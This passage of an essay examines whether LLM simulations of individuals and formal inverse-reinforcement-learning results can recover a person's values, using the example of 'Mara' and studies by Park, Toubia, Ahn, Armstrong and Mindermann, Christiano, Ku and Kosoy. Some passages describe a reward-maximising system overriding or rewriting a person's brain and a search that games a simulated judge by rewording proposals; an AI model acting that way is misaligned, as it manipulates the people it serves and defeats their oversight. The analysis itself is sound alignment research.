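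The scores also depend on which round of answers is used for comparison. When the researchers used the second round, the combined simulation's score fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic simulation's score hardly changed. This is probably because answers from one sitting share influences that are gone two weeks later, such as a mood or a way of reading the scale, and a simulation can pick these up from the other answers in that sitting. The lower figure is more useful for value learning, since a person's values should last beyond a single sitting.

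The personality correlation in the table compares each participant's five simulated trait scores with her five real ones, so the correlation is higher if the simulation matches which traits run high in most people. When each trait is compared across participants instead, to test how well the simulation predicts who has more of it, the interview simulation's correlation averages 0.56, against 0.86 for the retest.

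Park and colleagues got the best survey score by fine-tuning (further training) Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with publicly available weights, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. It matched 75.2% of answers from people it hadn't trained on, up from 69.0% before fine-tuning, and covered about 79% of the distance. The same training with demographics alone reached 62.2%. This method needs hundreds of people's answers to the exact question. A system that uses a simulated person to judge new proposals won't have those answers, and if it did, it might not need the simulation.

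### Moral questions

The 30 GSS questions on social and moral attitudes come closest to a test of values. The combined simulation matched 69% of participants' answers and the demographic one matched 61%, while participants matched 79% of their own answers when asked again. The differences are clearer in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). It was 0.40 for the combined simulation, 0.16 for the demographic one and 0.62 for the participants.

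A two-hour life-story interview alone predicted people's moral views less well than their answers to other survey questions did, with a kappa of 0.27 against 0.37. On facts and behaviour the interview did better, at 0.46 against 0.33. The survey may have an unfair advantage on attitudes, because it uses answers about neighbouring topics in the same format. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that enough autobiography will convey a person's values.

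The five experiments instead test how much a change in the situation moves people's responses. In one, on how perceived intent affects blame, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.41 among participants and 0.81 among their combined simulations. In another, on fairness and emotion, the figures were 0.37 and 2.71. In a third, on willingness to harm a stranger described in dehumanising terms, neither group showed a reliable effect. Across all five, the simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. More than a third of the exaggeration arises because simulations in the same condition differ from each other less than people do, and the rest arises because the simulations react more strongly than people to the change in the situation.

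A simulated Mara may respond to a morally loaded detail, such as the word "deliberately", far more strongly than Mara would. This is worrying if the simulation is to serve as a judge, because a system that searches for proposals the simulation will rate highly could gain more by rewording a proposal than by improving it.

### Paid choices

Rich self-reports did not reduce the error in predicting participants' choices in games about money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another. In the trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return; participants played both roles. In the public goods game, a player gets back fifty cents for each dollar she contributes to a common pot. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Participants could earn up to $10 in each round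 of the study.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic simulation's average error was 0.27 and the combined simulation's was 0.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting the sample's average choice for everybody gives an error of 0.28. The participants' retest error was 0.21, so they differed from each other in consistent ways, but none of the prompted simulations predicted those differences. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

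The self-reports did better when Park and colleagues checked whether the simulation could predict, within each game, who would give more and who less. The correlation averaged 0.11 for the combined simulation, 0.04 for the demographic one and 0.44 for the retest. So a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire help only a little in telling generous people from less generous ones.

The language model's default behaviour seems to explain much of the failure. With no information about the participants, the model sent half its money in the trust game, contributed half to the public good and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Real participants sent 68%, contributed 74% and cooperated 64% of the time. The combined simulations sent 52%, contributed 56% and cooperated 70% of the time. Personal information moved them away from the default in the prisoner's dilemma but hardly at all in the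 other two games.

Park and colleagues call this "hyper-rationality", meaning that the simulations come closer than people do to the choice that earns the most, but the label fits poorly. On their own measure, most of the excess comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, second players returned 47% of the tripled money on average, so sending everything was the most profitable choice, yet the simulations sent less than people did. Their choices look more like a habit of splitting the money in half than like calculation.

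This is a serious problem for value learning, whatever the cause. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may record the values people express without capturing how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved. Mara would have told the interviewer, sincerely, that she meant to stop eating meat. A simulation built from her words should be good at predicting what she promises but worse at predicting what she orders. Adding records of behaviour, such as the logs of everyday computer use that the researchers mention, might help. But better prediction wouldn't settle whether Mara's promises or her food choices show what she values.

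### Steadier and tidier than the original

For 200 participants, the researchers ran the same simulation twice and compared its consistency with the participants' own.

| Test | Combined simulation, run twice | Same participants, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| GSS questions, same answer | 95% | 80% |
| Personality items, same answer | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games, same choice | 87% | 53% |

When the games were repeated, people made the same choice only about half the time, while their simulations did so almost nine times in ten. The comparison is a little unfair, since no time passes for the simulation between runs. But if Mara would give a stranger half of her money on some days and nothing on others, her simulation will probably choose the same one each time. A system that takes the simulation's answer as its target would then receive a firm instruction on a matter where Mara has no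 firm view. Running the simulation again wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give the same answer.

Asking for probabilities works better. Park and colleagues had the model state how likely each answer was, and its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. They were also informative. On a standard forecasting score, the combined simulation improved by 28% on a forecast that used only the sample's spread of answers, compared with 3% for the demographic simulation. But a probability of 60% can mean either that Mara wavers or that the model has too little information about her, and calibration doesn't distinguish the two. The difference matters in practice because asking her questions can fill gaps in a system's information but won't make her more decided.

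Simulations also tie people's opinions too closely to their political ideology. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.38 among combined simulations and 0.57 among demographic ones. A simulation of someone with an unusual mixture of views, such as a conservative who votes for every animal-welfare law, is therefore likely to lose some of that mixture, which a copy of one particular person is supposed to preserve.

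### The funhouse mirrors

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues created a second large test bed, the public dataset Twin-2K-500. Over four sessions, 2,058 US participants answered more than 500 questions covering personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on bias. The last session repeated some earlier questions to measure consistency. Simulations built from the data predicted held-out answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which participants' repeated answers matched their earlier ones.

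*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that those figures came without a comparison to demographics-only simulations. The held-out questions also came from famous experiments that a language model could have read about in training. Toubia is a co-author of this paper too, so this is partly self-criticism. The group invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. The topics ranged from fairness and privacy to luxury goods and sharing news articles. Each simulation received its person's full record, about 128,000 characters of earlier answers, and then answered the same new questions as that person.

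Accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the person's actual answer, so predicting 6 when the person says 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation shows whether the predictions reflect differences between people on a given question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
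| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Simulations given more than 500 of a person's answers were no more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts, and barely more accurate than those given no information about the person. The correlation improved, but only to 0.197, which is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

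They also list five distortions. Simulations stay too close to the underlying model's standard answers, follow demographic stereotypes, represent some groups less accurately than others, lean in particular ideological directions and behave too rationally. The first two matter most for a target made from one person, because they replace that person with a generic one. Park and colleagues later ran the same checks on their newer simulations and got a better result. Their combined simulation matched the person it was based on for 73% of GSS questions and matched a generic simulation for 64%. When it differed from the generic answer, it matched the person about two-thirds of the time.

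### Does personal detail add individual information?

These results seem to conflict. Personal detail raised accuracy by twelve percentage points in one project and by almost nothing in the other. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer the most useful way of sorting this out. They split person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts, which one can write as

$$z_{pi} = m_i + u_p + v_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

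Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, $u_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, $v_{pi}$ is her stable reaction to this question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that varies between occasions. Liking jazz more than most people do while disliking coriander would belong to $v_{pi}$, as would caring about chickens. A person's values, so far as a questionnaire can capture them, are mostly in $v_{pi}$.

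Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in answers was stable and how much was noise. After they subtracted the average answer, more than half of the remaining variance (54.8%) came from people's stable reactions to particular questions, 6.4% from their general tendencies and 38.8% from noise. Participants' own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific part, while the simulation recovered about 10%.

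Ahn and colleagues scored simulations from four public datasets against a baseline that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers. The baseline scored higher every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy and the simulation 89.0%, which makes the 88% originally reported for the dataset look much less impressive. The simulations did use some information about the person they simulated. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the mega-study's predictions among participants, the share of individual variation explained fell from an already small 4.44% to almost zero.

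The simulations leave about 95% of individual variation unexplained, though some of the missing information is in the participants' records. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.00% of the variation in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, where the simulation explained 5.28%. The comparison is uneven, because the regression was trained on other participants' answers to the same question and the language model doesn't get those answers. But the simulations' failure to explain most individual variation doesn't depend on that comparison.

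In the mega-study, fine-tuning raised the spread of the simulations' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific variation they captured fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. The simulations became more different from each other without becoming more like the people they were meant to simulate. A designer who checked only whether the simulations were realistically diverse would have chosen the worse model.

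Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, ask whether simulations provide enough information about individuals for a study to recruit fewer real people and still reach a sound conclusion. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and added one on how partisans think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party ought to help. The simulations could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and fuller personal records improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

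Park and colleagues used a newer model and had interviews, but they probably found so much more mainly because their questions were closely related to the records. GSS attitudes come in clusters, and their simulations had a participant's answers to the rest of the cluster, whereas the mega-study's questions covered new topics. Ahn and colleagues found the same split within Twin-2K-500. The simulation captured 13.4 points of question-specific variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 on the 29 questions outside the policy task, although people's reactions to those were almost as stable. The phrase "item-mean surrogate" seems about right for a simulation answering a question unlike anything in its records, but it is too harsh for the combined GSS simulation, which beats the most common answer by 13.5 points.

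### Unfamiliar, costly and slow choices

A simulated judge has to rate proposals that the person it simulates was never asked about, and the evidence that it can do so accurately is weak. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 social-science experiments. It explained 7.57% of individual variation in those experiments and 0.73% in 40 others that it hadn't seen. An ordinary model without the fine-tuning explained 1.77% in the same 40.

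An average over survey questions is also a poor measure of the worst cases. The 72.8% figure weights every GSS question equally, regardless of its importance. A simulation can have a high average and still make a few very large errors, and a search for highly rated plans tends to find those errors.

The largest stake in any of the paid games was a few dollars, and medical decisions are a harder case. Some bioethicists have proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and records to predict which treatment she would choose once she can no longer speak for herself. Here too, if most people in a given condition would refuse a ventilator, a predictor that always predicts refusal will score well but be wrong about exactly the patients whose wishes are unusual. A retest is also hard to interpret, because a healthy person who answers a hypothetical question the same way two weeks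 later may still want something different when she is actually in hospital.

Many of the choices that reveal most about someone's values take years, such as staying in a marriage, looking after a parent, or giving up a career for a cause. They consist of many small decisions, each of which changes the person who makes the next one. Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks, and the Twin-2K-500 study did so after about four. Follow-ups that short can show whether someone still says they intend to stop eating meat, but not whether they do stop.

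## Can values be read off a perfect simulation?

Suppose someone overcomes every practical difficulty and builds a simulation that perfectly predicts what Mara would choose in any situation, including slow and expensive ones that no researcher has tested. Her household system can consult it before ordering dinner to predict exactly what she would do. To serve her, though, the system has to work out what she wants, and it can't infer that from her choices without an assumption about how she makes mistakes.

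### Splitting behaviour in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a precise version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. Most such methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and used two functions to describe a person.

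A reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state of the world, according to how much the person wants it. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and produces a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives one action for every state. All of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will goes into the planner, so

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The simulation supplies all of $\pi$, and the system has to find $p$ and $R$. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with Mara's behaviour if it produces her policy.

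Every reward function $R$ belongs to some compatible pair, because $R$ can be combined with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. Mara's behaviour therefore doesn't by itself rule out anything she might want.

Some of the compatible pairs are absurd. Let $R_\pi$ be a reward of 1 for whatever Mara would do in each state and 0 for anything else. Let $p_g$ be a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the rational thing to do if $R_\pi$ is the reward. Write $-p$ for the planner that gets everything backwards, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, and write $p_\pi$ for the planner that ignores its input. Then

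$$p_g(R_\pi) = \pi, \qquad (-p_g)(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi, \qquad p_\pi(0) = \pi.$$

Three different Maras would all vote for the animal-welfare laws and eat the chicken: a rational one who wants to do just what she does, an anti-rational one who wants the opposite, and one who wants nothing and follows a script. Reversing the signs of both $p$ and $R$ turns any compatible pair into another compatible pair, because $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. The table adds two more ordinary readings of Mara and shows what a system would do based on each one.

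| Reading of Mara | What she wants | How she acts on it | How a system would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Exactly what she does | Picks the best option | Support the laws, order chicken |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of what she does | Picks the worst option | Oppose the laws, order lentils |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a script | Anything at all |
| Values meat, votes for show | Chicken, and to seem kind | Competently | Order chicken, protect her image |
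| Values animals, weak will | Less animal suffering | Well when voting, badly at dinner | Support the laws, order lentils |

No experiment on the simulation would separate the last two. Ballots are secret, so Mara can't be voting to impress other people, but she may want to seem kind to herself. The designers could also switch off her craving for meat and see what she orders. If she orders lentils, they may have removed an obstacle to what she wanted all along, or they may have changed what she wants. A perfect simulation already contains her response to every such experiment, and both readings are consistent with all of those responses.

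The split between planner and reward stays ambiguous however many environments a system observes a person in, unlike the ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Some of those are harmless. For example, doubling all of a person's rewards changes neither her behaviour nor her preferences. Others disappear when the system observes a rational person in enough different environments.

The possible harm is large. If $V_R^{\pi'}$ is the total reward a system can expect from following policy $\pi'$ and $V_R^*$ is the most it could have got, its regret is

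$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R) = V_R^* - V_R^{\pi'}.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the system might follow, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the worst possible. Mara's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so the system can't rule that one out.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

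Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, but scientists still choose among them, partly by preferring simple ones. Nobody would explain Mara's behaviour by supposing that she is perfectly perverse. So a natural response to the theorem is that the system should choose the simplest compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A universal prior, a probability distribution over all programs, turns this into a preference by roughly halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Now take any compatible pair $(p, R)$. Running the planner on the reward produces Mara's policy, and the instruction to do that is short, so for some small constant $c$,

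$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

A program for the policy also needs only a short addition to become a program for the indifferent pair: "ignore the reward and do this". So

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c.$$

The indifferent pair is therefore within a few bits of the simplest possible pair. The same argument applies to the rational and anti-rational pairs built from $R_\pi$. The constant depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer about Mara is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what that means.

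Their claim that a sensible account of a person is much more complex is a conjecture, which they support with evidence. They could hardly prove it, since a formal definition of "sensible" would come close to solving the original problem. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is for each person in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles, they disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible account of Mara would therefore contain information about whoever is judging her that isn't in her behaviour.

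A simplicity prior can fail in the way the conjecture describes even if human irrationality is not endlessly complicated. A perfect policy arguably already contains the size of every bias, so the only extra information is a convention for which patterns to call biases. That convention might be fairly short, but even a page of ordinary text comes to thousands of bits after compression, and an extra thousand bits reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about $2^{1000}$.

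The sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a sensible pair $(p, R)$ exists, its reverse $(-p, -R)$ takes only a couple more minus signs to write, or in some languages is slightly shorter. A simplicity prior may still favour one of the two, since a ten-bit difference in length gives odds of about a thousand to one. But which one it favours depends on the programming language, so the result is not evidence about Mara.

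Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but absurd pairs are still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard absurd pairs. But one can still construct an absurd pair that meets this requirement by dividing the possible situations into two groups, treating the person as indifferent in one and rational in the other, and adjusting the groups until the complexity balances.

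For Mara, the two ordinary readings would probably be about equally long, because both have to reproduce the same facts, such as that she orders lentils when her vegetarian friend is at the table and chicken when she is tired. One reading treats these as facts about what she wants at different times, and the other as facts about when she gives in to temptation. Moving them from the reward to the planner barely changes the length of the description.

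### Unlimited data and the model of error

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers this problem wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

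With a perfectly accurate model of Mara, a system could act like her. To do better than she does, it also needs a model of her errors, to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Improving predictive accuracy, the usual method in machine learning, can't guide the work, because every pair of values and error model that fits her behaviour predicts it equally well.

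The error models that researchers commonly use are very simple. One popular assumption is that a person chooses each action with a probability that rises with its value:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}.$$

Suppose Mara orders chicken on four evenings in five. A system using this model calculates

$$\beta\,[V(\text{chicken}) - V(\text{lentils})] = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.4$$

and concludes that chicken is better by her own lights. The fifth evening counts as the slip. If her real problem is weak will, a year of further dinners will only make the system more confident of the wrong answer, since the model has no place for a mistake that she makes most of the time.

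Christiano grants that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains. For example, a system can assume that a driver knows where she is going and drives sensibly. He doesn't think the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences are far-reaching and people's judgement is much worse.

He also suspects that cognitive science might eventually show that the question isn't well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that a single utility function neglects values that a person can't measure against each other. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, is more optimistic. She imagines humans meeting a cooperative alien species with its own values and biases. She thinks that after generations of study by thousands of brilliant people, we would probably come to understand what the aliens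 valued, and that if people can do this, then in principle a machine can too. That is plausible, but the theorem also applies to those people, so their answer must come from the data together with the many ideas they already have about what wanting something looks like.

Another difficulty arises if the system somehow gets the split right and correctly infers that Mara values animals and has a weak will. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that maximises a person's reward gains by overriding her whenever her own policy falls short of the best one. It could adjust Mara's brain so that she never wants chicken again, and this would be an improvement by the reward function it has learned. Their formalism can at least distinguish informing someone from manipulating her, because manipulation leads her to act in ways that score badly on her original reward. But it contains no notion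 of mental integrity or self-determination, so it gives no reason to leave a weak will alone.

### Adding assumptions

People infer what others want every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. Value learning is therefore still possible under the theorem, but somebody has to supply the assumptions.

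*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, assumes that a person plans only part of the way, acts, and then plans again. A system that makes this assumption can recognise someone's goal even when her plan fails, and can offer to help. This assumption fits someone who walks into a dead end because she didn't look far enough ahead. Mara's dinners, if they are failures at all, are a different kind, because she knows where chicken comes from.

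A weak assumption is enough to exclude the absurd pairs. Nearly everyone would accept that people tend to get what they want somewhat more often than chance, which rules out the anti-rational Mara. But Mara's friends disagree about assumptions that are each true of many people. The system orders lentils if it assumes that people act against their values when they are tired or tempted, and chicken if it assumes that people describe their values in flattering terms. A wrong assumption can also be worse than none. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a system with a mistaken model of someone's reward can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

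A language model trained on a large amount of human writing has presumably absorbed many of these shared assumptions, and designers could use it to supply them. It would probably be good at dismissing the absurd readings. For Mara, it would give roughly what people in general would say about a woman who votes one way and eats another, and people disagree about that. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describes a similar division of work in Armstrong's later research agenda, where people choose the assumptions, definitions and methods, and the AI does most of the inferring.

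### Asking her

Mara has said that she means to stop eating meat. To treat her statement as evidence about $R$, the system has to assume that people's remarks about their mistakes are more reliable than the behaviour itself. Ignoring her own account of her errors seems perverse, but formally, saying something is just another action. The planner that produces her dinners also produces her promises, and it may make insincere promises, or sincere ones that reflect a wish to be admired.

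That assumption is often reasonable but not always safe, because people's reports about their values change with details as trivial as question order, and people are partly blind to their own biases. A perfect simulation would help with the first problem. Designers could ask the simulated Mara about chicken in a thousand different ways, after different questions and in different moods, and rely on her answer only where it hardly changes. This wouldn't work with today's behavioural simulations, because they give steadier answers than the people they imitate.

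The second problem remains even if the answer is completely stable, because someone can deceive herself for her whole life and give the same account of herself every time. If Mara's friends think her good intentions are only talk, hearing them repeated a thousand times won't change their minds.

### Looking inside

The theorem concerns policies, so it doesn't directly apply to evidence about how a person's brain produces her behaviour. An emulation would provide that evidence, but a behavioural simulation wouldn't, even if its predictions were perfect, because it doesn't reproduce how her brain works.

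Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the point with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She might want his money, or she might want to seduce him by letting him win, and in this hand those goals are exact opposites. Suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call, but anyone who reads the code can see which one is trying to win Bob's money and which is trying to seduce him.

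They can see it because the programmer gave the variables names such as "P_win", but nobody has labelled the variables in a brain. Reading Mara's values from her emulation therefore requires a rule for deciding which physical processes count as wanting, believing and making mistakes. Sotala, Ku and Kosoy each propose such a rule.

Sotala looks for values in affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a person's concepts. He starts from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward a learner can expect from then on. He hypothesises that the brain groups situations that have led to reward, forms a concept of them, and attaches a pleasant feeling to that concept, so that the person comes to value it for its own sake. A value learner would first find a person's sources of reward, such as food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts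 and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to rank possible outcomes.

This requires feelings to carry the brain's estimates of value, and Sotala admits that they may carry only some of these estimates, since people can want things they don't like. As a preliminary conjecture, he counts liking and mostly disregards wanting, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion. This is the kind of normative assumption the theorem calls for, made about brain states instead of behaviour. If Mara craves chicken but hardly enjoys it, the rule discounts the craving. If she enjoys it but also feels awful about the chickens, both feelings count and the rule doesn't settle the conflict. Sotala lists this among the gaps in his framework, which doesn't yet fully explain inner conflict or why people act against their higher-order desires.

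Feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats deprived of salt like it, and they want it even before they have tasted it in that state. A designer who mapped Mara's feelings would have to decide whether to do it when she was hungry or after she had eaten. Sotala does, however, have a sensible answer to the problem of overriding, which is that the system should apply the person's values to its own actions as well as to their results. If Mara would object to having her brain rewritten, the system may not do it.

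In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, June Ku tries to specify every step from brain to values in computer code. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain, though Ku thinks a whole brain emulation would probably work in place of the model. The system searches for a decision algorithm, a description in terms of beliefs and preferences, whose structure matches the brain's causal structure. Among the matching algorithms, it favours those that compress the brain's behaviour well and those that are charitable, meaning that they make the person coherent and good at pursuing her aims. It then assigns content to the beliefs and preferences, starting with sensations and building up to claims about what causes them.

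People also make higher-order decisions about what to value and how to decide, so the resulting preferences aren't yet the goal. *new metaethical ai summary and q and a at uc berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made those decisions better, without unrelated distortions of its values. To find it, the system simulates many ways the person might develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy her own standards for deciding. Ku also requires agential identity, which limits how much the simulated continuations can differ from the person she is now.

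Matching causal structure improves on judging by behaviour because it excludes any planner that corresponds to nothing in the brain. Charity also excludes the anti-rational Mara. But it could count against the weak-willed Mara too, since a woman who eats chicken because she wants to pursues her aims better than one who keeps failing to stop. Ku would presumably answer this at the higher-order stage. If Mara's own standards condemn decisions made from craving, the better continuations of her give up meat, but they may not if she has no such standard.

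A reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and asked how the system would tell a distortion from a value. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. This shifts the question to those standards, and it helps only if people have them and their brains represent them clearly enough to find. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter made the deeper objection that a being that could predict every particle in Mara's brain would have no use for beliefs and desires, and asked who would then judge one description of her in those terms better than another. Ku replied that a physical state really is a desire if it plays the right role in the brain. The commenter wanted the system to use humans' own standards for describing humans. That seems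 safer to me, although someone would have to write those standards down.

Nobody could run Ku's code on a brain in practice, because the running time would be beyond astronomical. Ku says she knows of nothing in the code that a computer couldn't calculate in principle, except exact Kolmogorov complexity, which designers could approximate.

Kosoy's proposal treats the user as a program running in the physical world. *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* calls it Physicalist Superimitation, formerly PreDCA, and describes it as a hypothesised protocol. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which programs are running and which of them are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. It discards hypotheses in which such an agent is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because they probably describe a simulation set up to deceive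 it. It identifies the user as the human whose actions are most closely connected to it, and adopts her utility function. It considers only the user as she was before it could change her, so it gains nothing by altering her.

To find the utility function, Kosoy uses a measure of competence. Roughly, a candidate $U$ gets the score

$$g(\pi \mid U) - K(U),$$

where $2^{-g}$ is the chance that a randomly drawn policy, with simple policies more likely, does at least as well at $U$ as the person does. A utility function scores well if the person is remarkably good at satisfying it and it doesn't take long to describe.

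This handles the absurd readings. If Mara wants nothing, every policy does as well as hers, so $g$ is zero. If she wants the opposite of what she does, almost every policy does at least as well as hers, so $g$ is close to zero. If she wants exactly what she does, $g$ is large, but describing that utility function takes about as many bits as describing her whole policy, so the two terms roughly cancel.

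These results depend on the assumption that people are competent at getting what they want, which is a problem in the case of Mara, who is weak-willed. If she wants less animal suffering, the very short policy "always order lentils" does better at dinner than hers. So the measure seems to favour readings on which she wants the chicken, unless the rest of her life outweighs her dinners. Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and that designers could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. But what to order for Mara tonight depends entirely on how they resolve it.

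The mathematics also does not yet guarantee a unique answer for agents that behave perfectly. Kosoy conjectured that the answer was unique, but after a reader's question she conceded that the conjecture was false as stated. Setting an agent's utility function to zero everywhere after an action it never takes leaves its behaviour optimal. A system might therefore learn that Mara would never do a certain thing without learning whether she finds it mildly distasteful or unbearable, which it would need to know if it ever had to trade one of her aversions against another. Kosoy suggested ways to repair the conjecture, and the protocol as a whole remains a research plan.

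### Which uses need the split

Imitation avoids the problem because it needs only $\pi$, which a perfect simulation supplies. The system does not have to determine which of Mara's dinners were mistakes.

Using the simulation as a judge avoids having to infer Mara's values only if the designers take its ratings at face value. Those ratings come from the same planner as her dinner choices, so they contain her errors of judgement too. If the designers instead want the system to treat a rating as evidence of what she values, they need a model of how her ratings go wrong, so they face Christiano's problem again.

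In deliberation, the approach indirect normativity takes, the simulated Mara can ask herself whether her dinners are failures of will, so the designers don't have to write an error model. They still have to choose the conditions in which she thinks, and trust that under those conditions she will correct more mistakes than she adds.

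## Can a simulated person's deliberation define an AI's goal?

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano tried to specify the conditions for such thinking mathematically. The designers define a number that depends on what a simulated Mara concludes, and build an AI system whose only goal is to maximize that number.

### From recordings to a number

The construction begins with one person in a closed room. Equipment records what reaches her, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and what she does in response, $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and the records can include brain scans. The definition then picks out the shortest program that would have responded in the same way. Roughly,

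$$H = \text{the shortest program } h \text{ with } h(x_1,\dots,x_t) = y_t \text{ for every recorded } t.$$

Finding $H$ would mean searching through all possible programs, which no real computer could finish. But a definition of $H$ only has to specify which program it is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the scheme, compares $H$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but hard to calculate exactly.

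Next, the definition connects $H$ to $T$, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. Christiano says in *formalizing value extrapolation*, the online discussion he started about the proposal, that a version of Python with unlimited memory would be enough. The simulated Mara types in programs and reads the results for as long as she likes. He expects her to start by making herself a very pleasant place to work and finding company, perhaps copies of herself or people from simulated worlds like Earth. Then they would work out what the AI should do.

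She could still ruin the process by starting a program that never ends. The designers could have $T$ cancel anything that runs for more than a million years, but she may eventually need longer calculations than any fixed limit allows. One commenter suggested adding an instruction that reports whether a given program will ever stop, which is possible only because the computer is imaginary.

When she has finished, she reports a single number. The AI takes the action $a$ that makes its estimate of that number highest:

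$$U = \text{the number } H \text{ reports after using } T, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

This looks odd because the definition of $U$ doesn't mention the AI's action. $U$ is a fixed mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of π, so nothing that happens in Mara's kitchen can change it. The AI's action is connected to $U$ through the simulated Mara. With unlimited computing power, she can simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them, watch what it does, and report a high number only if it behaves well. This works only if the AI treats its choice as also settling what every accurate simulation of it does. Updateless decision theory, which Christiano had in mind, is meant to allow this. A commenter described the arrangement as a trade in which the simulated people, who care about our world but control only the number, offer the AI a high number, which is all it cares about,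 in return for using its power over our world well.

The AI only has to reason about what the process would output, without having to run it. Similarly, a person can be confident, without simulating anything, that a thoughtful Mara would give a low number to a world full of torture.

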